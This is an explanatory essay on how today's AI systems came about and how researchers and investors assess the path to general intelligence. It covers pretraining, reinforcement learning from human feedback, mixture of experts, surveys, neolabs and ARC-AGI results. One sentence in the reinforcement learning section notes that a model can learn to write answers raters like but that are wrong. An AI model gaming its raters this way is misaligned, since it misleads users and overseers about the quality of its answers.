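Vaswani and colleagues needed about 4.5 million English sentences with German translations to train a translation system. Training a system to predict the next word requires only text, because the correct answer is the word that comes next in the text. Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM had predicted words by counting word sequences. In the early 2000s, Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of attention, and his colleagues used a neural network to predict them.

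During training, the model assigns a probability p to the word that comes next in the text, and its loss is −ln p. If p is 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 1%, the loss is 4.6. Back-propagation changes the weights to reduce the average loss over a huge amount of text. Learning grammar reduces the loss, and so does learning facts. A model can't reliably predict the word after "The capital of Australia is" without some record of the fact.

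In 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books, then trained it a little more on each of several tasks, such as answering questions. It beat the best existing systems on nine of twelve data sets, although many of those systems were designed for one task. Researchers who had built separate programs for translation, summarising and question answering could now start from the same pretrained model.

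The amount of training data has since grown greatly. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on a predecessor of K3, describes further pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. A token is a word, part of a word or a small piece of an image.

### Reinforcement learning

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, which is often not what a user wants. Developers correct this with a method that came from research on games and control. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a network to play backgammon at close to the level of the best humans, mainly by having it play against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The rules of both games determine who has won, so a program can work out the reward, but no such rule determines whether an answer is helpful.

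In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the rule with human ratings. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that fitted the answers:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A's score is 2 and B's is 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. The robot then practised to raise its score and learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. However, a model can also learn to write answers that raters like but that are wrong.

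The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, using mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before an adjustment for how much the rewards vary. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

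Reinforcement learning would achieve almost nothing with a language model that started from random weights, because the model would practically never solve an equation and so would have almost no successes to learn from. Pretraining produces a model that is sometimes right, and reinforcement learning then makes it right more often. In current systems, language modelling and reinforcement learning each make up for a weakness of the other, though some researchers treat language modelling and pure reinforcement learning as rival routes to general intelligence.

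### Mixture of experts

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, or 3.7%, for each token. The idea that makes this possible dates from 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They divided a vowel-recognition task among several small networks, each of which learned to handle some of the cases. Two of the four researchers worked in a department of brain and cognitive sciences. The paper presented the method as a link between two apparently different approaches, ordinary supervised networks and competitive learning, in which units compete to respond to an input.

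Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a layer that fits inside a larger network. Its output is

y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that a small gating network gives to that expert. The gate scores all the experts, keeps the k highest scores and applies a softmax to them. Every other expert gets a weight of zero, so the computer doesn't have to run it. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27, and the other two stay idle.

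The gate tends to keep selecting the same few experts. Those experts then get more training and improve, so the gate selects them even more. The team therefore added a penalty for uneven use, based on each expert's total gate weight over a batch of examples. If two experts have totals of 9 and 1, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 4, so the penalty is a constant times (4/5)², or 0.64. Equal totals give a penalty of zero.

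A model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word) than models that used the same amount of computation but had no large pool of experts. The experts sat between layers of LSTMs, a recurrent design. Expert layers remained in use after the transformer replaced LSTMs. Noam Shazeer worked on both the paper that introduced this expert layer and the one that introduced the transformer.

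*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language review, describes a common design in which a gate selects a few of many small experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 all use it but differ in how they balance the load and whether every token also goes through a shared expert. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), its technical report. Researchers have not agreed on whether experts should differ in size or whether several layers should share them. The first few layers of DeepSeek's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replace the learned gate with a fixed formula that assigns each token to its experts by the token's number in the vocabulary.

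### Pictures and sound

Vision researchers used to design feature detectors by hand and later trained convolutional networks. Speech researchers used statistical models of how one sound follows another, and language researchers used grammars and then word counts. A transformer takes any sequence of lists of numbers as input, and it makes little difference whether the lists represent words, pictures or sounds.

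In 2020 a team at Google cut photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and had a transformer treat each square like a word. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares, each containing 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours). Multiplying these numbers by a table of learned weights produces a list of the length the transformer needs. When trained on hundreds of millions of images, the model matched or beat the best convolutional networks. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, recognises speech with a transformer that processes short slices of sound.

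Developers then began to build single models that handle text, pictures and other media. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on pictures and text together, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Google's Gemma 4 12B feeds sound, pictures and video straight into the same network as text, according to Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of diagrams and specifications. Many other models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, still process pictures in a separate network first.

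Vision and language researchers came to share a design even though vision papers still rarely cite language papers, as Muntakim and colleagues found.

### Proof checkers

Some recent results also use symbolic AI, which works alongside the neural network rather than inside it. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Programs have proved theorems by symbolic rules since the 1950s. They could check a step easily, but their search for the right step ran into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. A language model has the opposite strengths, since it is good at guessing the next step but is sometimes wrong.

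These lines of research work very well together. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. The result concerns two quantities that look almost identical, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. The AI systems proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's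 size.

A proof checker can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, since it accepts or rejects any proof without human help. But it only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that the statement means what they intended, and most questions outside mathematics and programming have no such checker.

### Lines that contributed little

Many other lines of research have left little or no mark on current language models so far:

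- the hand-written rules of expert systems, and the large collections of common-sense facts that people typed in by hand;
- hand-built grammars, which early machine translation relied on;
- Bayesian networks, since a language model outputs probabilities but contains no explicit diagram of causes;
- genetic algorithms, which lost to back-propagation as a way to train large networks, although some recent systems use evolutionary search to improve programs that a language model writes;
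- artificial life;
- support vector machines and fuzzy logic;
- Rodney Brooks's robots without internal models.

Several of these methods are useful elsewhere, and some may come back into use. But the sceptics are right that the list is long, and nobody in 1995 could have reliably picked out the few lines of research that would matter. One of those few, the mixture of experts, was first used in very large models more than twenty years after it was introduced.

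### How alike the leading systems are

The developers of the best closed models disclose little about how those models are designed, so comparisons have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Open-weight models are therefore a reasonable guide to how leading systems work, though a company could be keeping a very different design secret. They are also getting harder to study, because companies' technical reports are often less detailed than they used to be, according to Raschka (2026) in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*.

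Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts how many of the 138 models in his gallery use each kind of attention. Some models are counted under more than one kind.

| Design | Models |
|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention and close relatives, where several queries share keys and values | 96 |
| Multi-head latent attention and close relatives, which store keys and values in compressed form | 36 |
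| Attention mixed with recurrent or similar layers | 31 |
| Attention mainly in its 2017 form | 4 |
| No attention | 1 |

In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) writes that the models he compared all derive from the original GPT and that several designs work well. All but one of the models use some form of attention. He thinks differences in performance probably come from the data and training rather than the design.

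Current designs are moving away from the pure transformer by bringing back recurrence, which Vaswani and colleagues removed in 2017. To write the next word, a standard transformer needs the stored keys and values of all the earlier ones, so its memory use grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead keeps a summary of fixed size, which can lose details. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B uses attention in all 64 of its layers and needs 256 kilobytes of extra memory for every token. Qwen3.8 27B uses attention in only 16 of its 64 layers and needs 64 kilobytes per token. In Kimi K3, the largest open model, 69 of the 93 layers are recurrent.

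The number of independent designs is also much smaller than 138. Kimi K2 is a scaled-up version of DeepSeek-V3, and Kimi K2.5 has nearly the same design. Z.ai's GLM-5 adopted two of DeepSeek's forms of attention. A German-English model called Soofi S copies the design of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged, and several other entries are existing models with further training. The gallery contains only language models, so it can't show whether some other kind of system is catching up.

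### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Similar results might be more interesting than similar designs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are coming to represent the world in the same way, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The hypothesis is that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and it is named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

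The main evidence from Huh and colleagues comes from comparing vision models with language models on a thousand or so captioned photographs. A vision model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each photograph, the researchers found the ten others closest to it in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If seven of those captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap is 0.7. They found that the average overlap rose as the models got larger and better.

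The overlap was still small. The best pairs reached about 0.16, when two unrelated models would get about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether to read 0.16 as weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

Two years later, Gröger and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious challenge in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that larger models can get higher similarity scores even if their representations are no more alike. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs to compare, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. If the scores were independent random noise, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5.

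To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the pairs no longer matched, and measured how much similarity remained (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data largely stopped rising with model size, while measures of shared neighbours kept rising. Larger models therefore seem to become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

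Agreement about the whole arrangement also remains an open question, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the upward trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation.

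If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the sceptical argument, because research groups that use different methods would be finding the same structure. However, most of the tests compare one kind of neural network with another. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the idea to world models, an area it describes as largely unexplored. Even a perfect shared representation would not amount to general intelligence, because a system could accurately represent which things are alike and still be unable to plan or keep learning.

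### Other reasons for agreement

AI companies could be building similar systems because they have all found the best method, but there are several less flattering explanations.

One reason AI companies use similar methods is that they copy each other. Developers read each other's reports and reuse each other's designs, and they can also train a model on a rival's answers, a practice called distillation. Less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies had done this illicitly, according to ITmedia's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026). If ten companies copy a design from one, their agreement is only slightly better evidence for the design than one company's opinion. It adds a little because companies presumably copy what works, but they can only choose among methods that somebody has already developed at great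 expense.

Most developers also train on much the same public text from the internet, so their models will tend to have the same knowledge and mistakes.

Hardware also affects which designs succeed. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that earlier attempts to switch parts of a network on and off had struggled because graphics processors are much better at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program. The transformer became the standard design partly because it suited those processors. Researchers may have settled on the design that runs best on the chips they can buy, an example of what Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery".

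Agreement on a method can also be temporary. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues described recurrent networks, especially LSTMs, as "firmly established as state of the art" for language. The transformer replaced them within a few years. Researchers had good reason to agree on LSTMs, which were the best method available, but their agreement was no evidence that LSTMs could be improved much further.

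## What researchers believe and where new laboratories place their money

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, but many AI researchers doubt that larger versions of them will reach general intelligence. As evidence, people usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It appeared in March 2025 in a report on the future of the field by 24 experienced researchers.

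### The AAAI survey

The AAAI (2025) survey received 475 responses. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report's reasons were that current systems planned poorly over long periods, could not learn continuously, lacked a structured memory of particular events and reasoned badly about causes. The first two are also on Bouchard's list of unsolved problems.

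The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about; only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI. News sites such as TechSpot reported the figure as a share of all 475. If only 150 people answered, chance could shift the result by about seven percentage points either way, which would still leave a large majority. Self-selection is harder to allow for, because people who choose to answer questions about AGI may hold stronger views on it than their colleagues. And "corporate research" covers many companies that have never trained a large model, so the survey is weak evidence of what people at the leading laboratories think.

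The wording of the question matters more. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 two months before the report came out, and a respondent could have counted that kind of training either as a current approach or as the new idea that scaling lacked. The question also gave no date. Someone who expected AGI within five years but thought it would take one new invention as well as scaling should have answered "unlikely".

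In the same survey, 62% of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. "Half" is hard to define here. When a language model writes a proof and Lean checks it, the symbolic part could be seen as a small accessory or as the only reason to trust the result. But those respondents presumably expected a combination of methods, so they would not have seen a field with several methods as a bad sign.

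### Whether opinion has moved

In the closest newer survey, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts, to need a breakthrough.

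The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference between 76% and 52% is not evidence that doubt has fallen. A researcher can believe both that scaling alone will fail and that ordinary improvements, well short of a breakthrough, will be enough. With 103 respondents, the 52% could also be off by about ten points.

In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which makes 66%. Adding the 52.4% who said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough gives 118.4%, so at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers, assuming everyone answered both questions. Using the AAAI survey to show that AGI is distant therefore requires assuming that breakthroughs take a long time, and a fair number of researchers evidently disagree.

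A panel of 12 experts reached a similar view of scaling in November 2026, in the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. According to Constantin (2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks that good new data is running short and that scaling costs too much. It expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The panel's view isn't fully independent of the AAAI report, because its chair, Michael Wooldridge, was also on the AAAI panel, and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed to the AAAI chapter on AGI.

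Researchers' dates for general intelligence have mostly moved closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey the median researcher gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2060, and a year later by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a more recent panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with good forecasting records. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a forecasting survey whose respondents gave a median of 2030, much earlier than the researchers' 2047.

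| Who answered | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better than people, without help | Even chance by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines could fully take over every occupation | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
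| AI Futures Project respondents | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Cybernews respondents, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 66% say it exists or will within five years |

The first two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. A machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job, except those where customers insist on a human. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have had such jobs in mind, or may not have thought very carefully. It adds that forecasting takes different skills from research, since someone can publish good papers on one kind of algorithm without knowing much about trends across the field.

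The 2050 midpoint assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Together the two figures imply about a 40% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though combining two medians gives only an approximation.

These experts have changed their minds little. In mid-2025 they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 at an average of 7.86 on a ten-point scale, and nine months later at 8.06. They may be changing their minds too slowly. They also forecast a measure by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates how long a task can take them before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

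Some people who follow AI more closely have changed their views faster. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracks the dates given by well-known forecasters. Most of them moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. By November 2026 several prominent AI safety researchers were openly frightened. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) attributes much of this fear to a METR report that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, largely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. The group is also small (two of the three people quoted are married to each other), so its members' opinions shouldn't count as independent evidence.

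Surveys can show what researchers think is missing and how much they disagree. They are much worse at showing how near AGI is, because nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Some of the doubt about scaling may just result from the spread of methods, if researchers lose confidence when respected colleagues switch to other approaches.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, so he had as much to do with scaling as anyone. In a November 2025 interview, he divided recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

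His explanation was that scaling gave companies a dependable way to turn money into better models, so everyone did the same thing. A research project might produce nothing, while a larger training run was fairly sure to produce an improvement. But the runs had become enormous. He thought another hundredfold increase would help but not transform what models can do, because they generalise much less well than people. He was also puzzled that models did so well on tests but much worse in practical work.

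Sutskever later clarified that he expected more scaling to keep bringing improvements, but thought something important would still be missing. He has ideas about what it is but has kept them to himself.

If he is right, the sceptical argument has the history backwards. In his view, the field narrowed when one method started to work and is widening again after years of success because researchers want something the method has not provided. This is only one man's account, but it fits the counts of papers, in which topics stopped becoming more diverse sometime between 2012 and 2017.

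### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun has argued for world models for decades. His present design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns an observation into a short list of numbers. Another, the predictor P, takes that list and an action a, and predicts the list for the next observation. If x is what the system sees now and y is what it sees next, training tries to reduce

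error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted list and the real one.

Suppose a robot pushes a cup across a table near a window, and leaves are moving outside. A system that predicts every pixel has to predict where each leaf will go, which is impossible and doesn't matter for the task. LeCun's system can omit the leaves from its summary and keep the cup's position. To plan, it can use its predictor to test many actions and choose the one that should bring the cup closest to its target position.

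In this design, if the encoder produces the same summary for every input, the error is zero even though the system has learned nothing. Designers therefore need an additional rule that keeps the summaries different from one another.

A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen, according to Transformer. But so far, planning with such models works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

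LeCun's supporters also point to how little practice people need to learn to drive. Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 supervised hours, which at 30 miles an hour is 1,500 miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair to the cars, because a teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move, and the cars drove many of their miles carrying passengers, after they could already drive. Even so, the difference is so large that it probably reflects a weakness in how the cars learn.

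LeCun still holds this view as strongly in 2026. Since leaving Meta, he has launched a company, AMI Labs, to build these systems, and he has joined Goldfeder and other researchers in arguing that LLMs have narrowed the search too much.

### Sutton's learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, observed that general methods which use a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. People who favour scaling often cite this "bitter lesson" because LLMs are such a method. But LLMs also draw on human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. By the same lesson, a system that learned everything from its own experience might eventually overtake them.

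In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a way of learning from experience called temporal difference learning. The system keeps an estimate V of how well things are likely to go from each situation, and corrects it after every step:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × (r + V(s′) − V(s))

Here s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, r is any reward received on the way, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 70% after the next move. With α = 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52. The program learns from every move without waiting for the end of the game. Tesauro's backgammon network learned this way, and Transformer notes that the brain's dopamine system appears to run the same algorithm.

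A system like this could keep learning for as long as it was in use, whereas developers normally fix an LLM's weights before releasing it. But it would have trouble getting started, because a program that had to discover mathematics or business by trial and error would hardly ever receive a reward, like a language model with random weights. Pretraining on human text solves this problem, but purists would like to do without it.

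### What people at the leading laboratories expect

The heads of the large laboratories are more optimistic, but they don't all think scaling is enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at Davos in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). At Davos a year later, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" (Fortune, 2026). The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. His list closely matches the AAAI panel's, although he runs one of the companies that the panel's findings seem to count against.

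Many people in these companies are confident for a different reason, which is that AI may take over the research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former employees of leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects on its own. In that case, an LLM would only have to be good enough at research to find whatever should replace it, even if it never became generally intelligent itself.

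Academics in the study were more doubtful that this would lead to explosive progress. The disagreement seems to be about two questions. One is whether research is mostly writing code and running experiments, which LLMs already do well, or depends on rarer ideas. The other is whether experiments would remain slow and expensive even if machines did the research. The sample can't show how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the team found ten of those through personal contacts and recommendations.

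The expectation has become bolder since then. In September 2026, 22 researchers wrote that AI could carry out most complex AI research projects within two years, including projects that take people months. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the group included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who work outside the companies.

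### How many new laboratories there are

Some of the doubters have started neolabs, which are new, investor-funded companies that put AI research before products. The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Singh adds in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that under 35% had released anything commercial and only slightly more than half had published code. Leonis Capital, an investment firm, counts 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion in funding since 2024. Its report, which appears in Chinese in Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), found that only 16 disclosed any revenue.

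The two counts differ because Leonis uses the word much more loosely. It includes makers of humanoid robots, companies that look for new drugs and materials, military software companies and Chinese firms. It also includes Mistral, a French company with about $400 million in annual revenue that is in most respects an ordinary LLM developer. The average amount raised per company is almost the same in both counts, about $790 million, so nearly all of the gap comes from the number of companies. The averages match partly by luck, because a few huge companies pull them up.

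American AI start-ups of all kinds raised $222 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The $23 billion that The Economist counted over two years is about a tenth of that. Most of the money in AI still goes elsewhere, much of it into data centres and chips for the current method.

### What the new companies keep and what they replace

Some neolabs hardly depart from the current method. Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build an open-source model, so it differs from OpenAI mainly in what it releases publicly. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has released a tool for customising existing models.

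Inception, founded by the Stanford professor Stefano Ermon, generates text using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A standard LLM produces one token at a time, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand steps. A diffusion model makes a rough guess at a whole stretch of text and then improves all of it over several rounds. If thirty rounds are enough, the answer could arrive much sooner, although each round takes more computation. The model still learns from human text, so diffusion may do little for continual learning or planning.

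Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with much less data. Ben Spector, a Stanford doctoral student, co-founded it with a new idea for training and no plan for a product. It raised $180 million in January 2026, when it had 11 employees. If it succeeds, the shortage of new text will matter less, and AI could learn subjects in which little text exists. Data efficiency is on both Bouchard's and Hassabis's lists.

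AMI Labs makes a larger change. It replaces word prediction with LeCun's method, which predicts summaries, and it adds planning. Auryth's blog post *Beyond scaling* reports that the lab has $1.03 billion in funding.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, and says it has "one goal and one product". Sutskever has told investors little more than that he has some promising ideas he wants to investigate.

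| Company | Keeps | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | LLMs | Who can use and modify the model |
| Inception | Neural networks trained on text | The order in which the model writes |
| Flapping Airplanes | Models trained on data | How much data they need |
| AMI Labs | Neural networks, self-supervised learning | What the model predicts, and how it chooses actions |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

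Every company that has described its methods is keeping neural networks. In 1995, when the alternatives included logic, fuzzy sets and artificial life, their work would all have counted as variations of one approach. In Leonis's much broader count, the nine laboratories in the group that includes probabilistic methods, safety research and some scientific work have 2% of the money.

### What the investment shows

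Lost faith in LLMs explains only some of the neolabs. Mint reports that many leading researchers think these models have effectively hit a dead end, a view the large companies dispute. Such doubts explain AMI Labs quite well, but not Reflection AI or Mistral, and much of the $94.3 billion went to companies that still build LLMs or make robots.

Hedging explains more. Google's investment arm GV backed Flapping Airplanes while Google was spending heavily on its own LLMs, and Google DeepMind has been building world models too. As in Kitcher's model, it can make sense to fund a method that will probably fail. Suppose Safe Superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. At its reported valuation of $32 billion, an investor would break even on average if the chance of success were 3.2%, or somewhat higher once later fundraising had diluted the shares. Someone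 could therefore think LLMs were very likely to win and still buy the shares. Investors might also recover some of their money after a failure, because large companies have sometimes paid well for the staff of unsuccessful laboratories.

Nvidia's investments are even weaker evidence about methods. It holds shares in 34 of Leonis's 119 companies, more than any venture capital firm, but almost all of these companies need chips whichever method succeeds.

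Plentiful money and a shortage of people explain much of the rest. Leonis thinks only a few thousand people can credibly lead the training of a model close to the state of the art. Large companies have offered some AI experts more than $300 million, and a neolab can compete only if its shares look valuable, so a high valuation is partly a recruiting tool. Thinking Machines raised money at a $12 billion valuation before it had a product. In late 2025 it sought a $50 billion valuation, although little about its research had changed publicly, and the deal fell through. Two of its founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, which suggests they thought OpenAI's method could still produce progress, although high pay could also explain the move.

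Leonis also describes how the large companies may create their own rivals. They have limited computing power and give most of it to researchers working on the main method. A researcher who believes strongly in another idea can now leave and raise money for it. Research outside the companies would then become more varied, even in years when the main method was improving quickly.

The neolab boom is poor evidence of how close AI is to general intelligence. Investors would fund alternatives to LLMs if LLMs were stuck, because something would have to replace them, but also if LLMs were doing very well, because the potential returns would look larger and nearer. Many of these companies will probably fail in either case. Ashu Garg, a partner at the investment firm Foundation Capital, expects the "vast majority" to end up with something only slightly better than what exists. Investors were also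 eager shortly before the expert-systems boom collapsed, so their enthusiasm doesn't prove that a technology is sound.

Nearly everyone quoted on these questions has money or a reputation at stake. Forecasts of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware, as Fortune (2025) points out, while LeCun and Sutskever raise money by saying that the same hardware won't be enough. Leonis invests in start-ups. LeCun held his view long before he had a company to promote, so self-interest doesn't explain it well. The most useful statements are probably those that don't help the speaker's own business. Hassabis, for example, admits that breakthroughs may be missing, and Sutskever admits that scaling will keep producing better models.

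## How far measured ability has risen while research stayed divided

AI systems' published scores on hard tests have risen steeply, especially in 2026. If the spread of methods were a sign of stagnation, those scores should have stayed roughly flat, so AI is not stagnant in the plainest sense. But the sceptics' conclusion is about general intelligence, and a system can get better at tests without becoming much more general. How far the scores count against the sceptics therefore depends on what each test measures.

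### Puzzles and unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't met before. In an ARC-AGI-2 task, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "colour each shape by how many holes it has", then apply it to a new grid. This takes no specialist knowledge. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task and at least two solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). So people can solve every task, though perhaps no single person could solve them all.

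*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the benchmark of the same name in May 2025. That December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported a score of 37.6% for the best commercial model. In November 2026 it listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for each level was

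(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, so a model that took 20 actions where a person took 10 got 25%. ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times the human count, which means that any level it solved would earn at least (1/5)², or 4%. With that limit, a model scoring 0.37% must have failed more than nine-tenths of the test.

The best scores rose very quickly after that.

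| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
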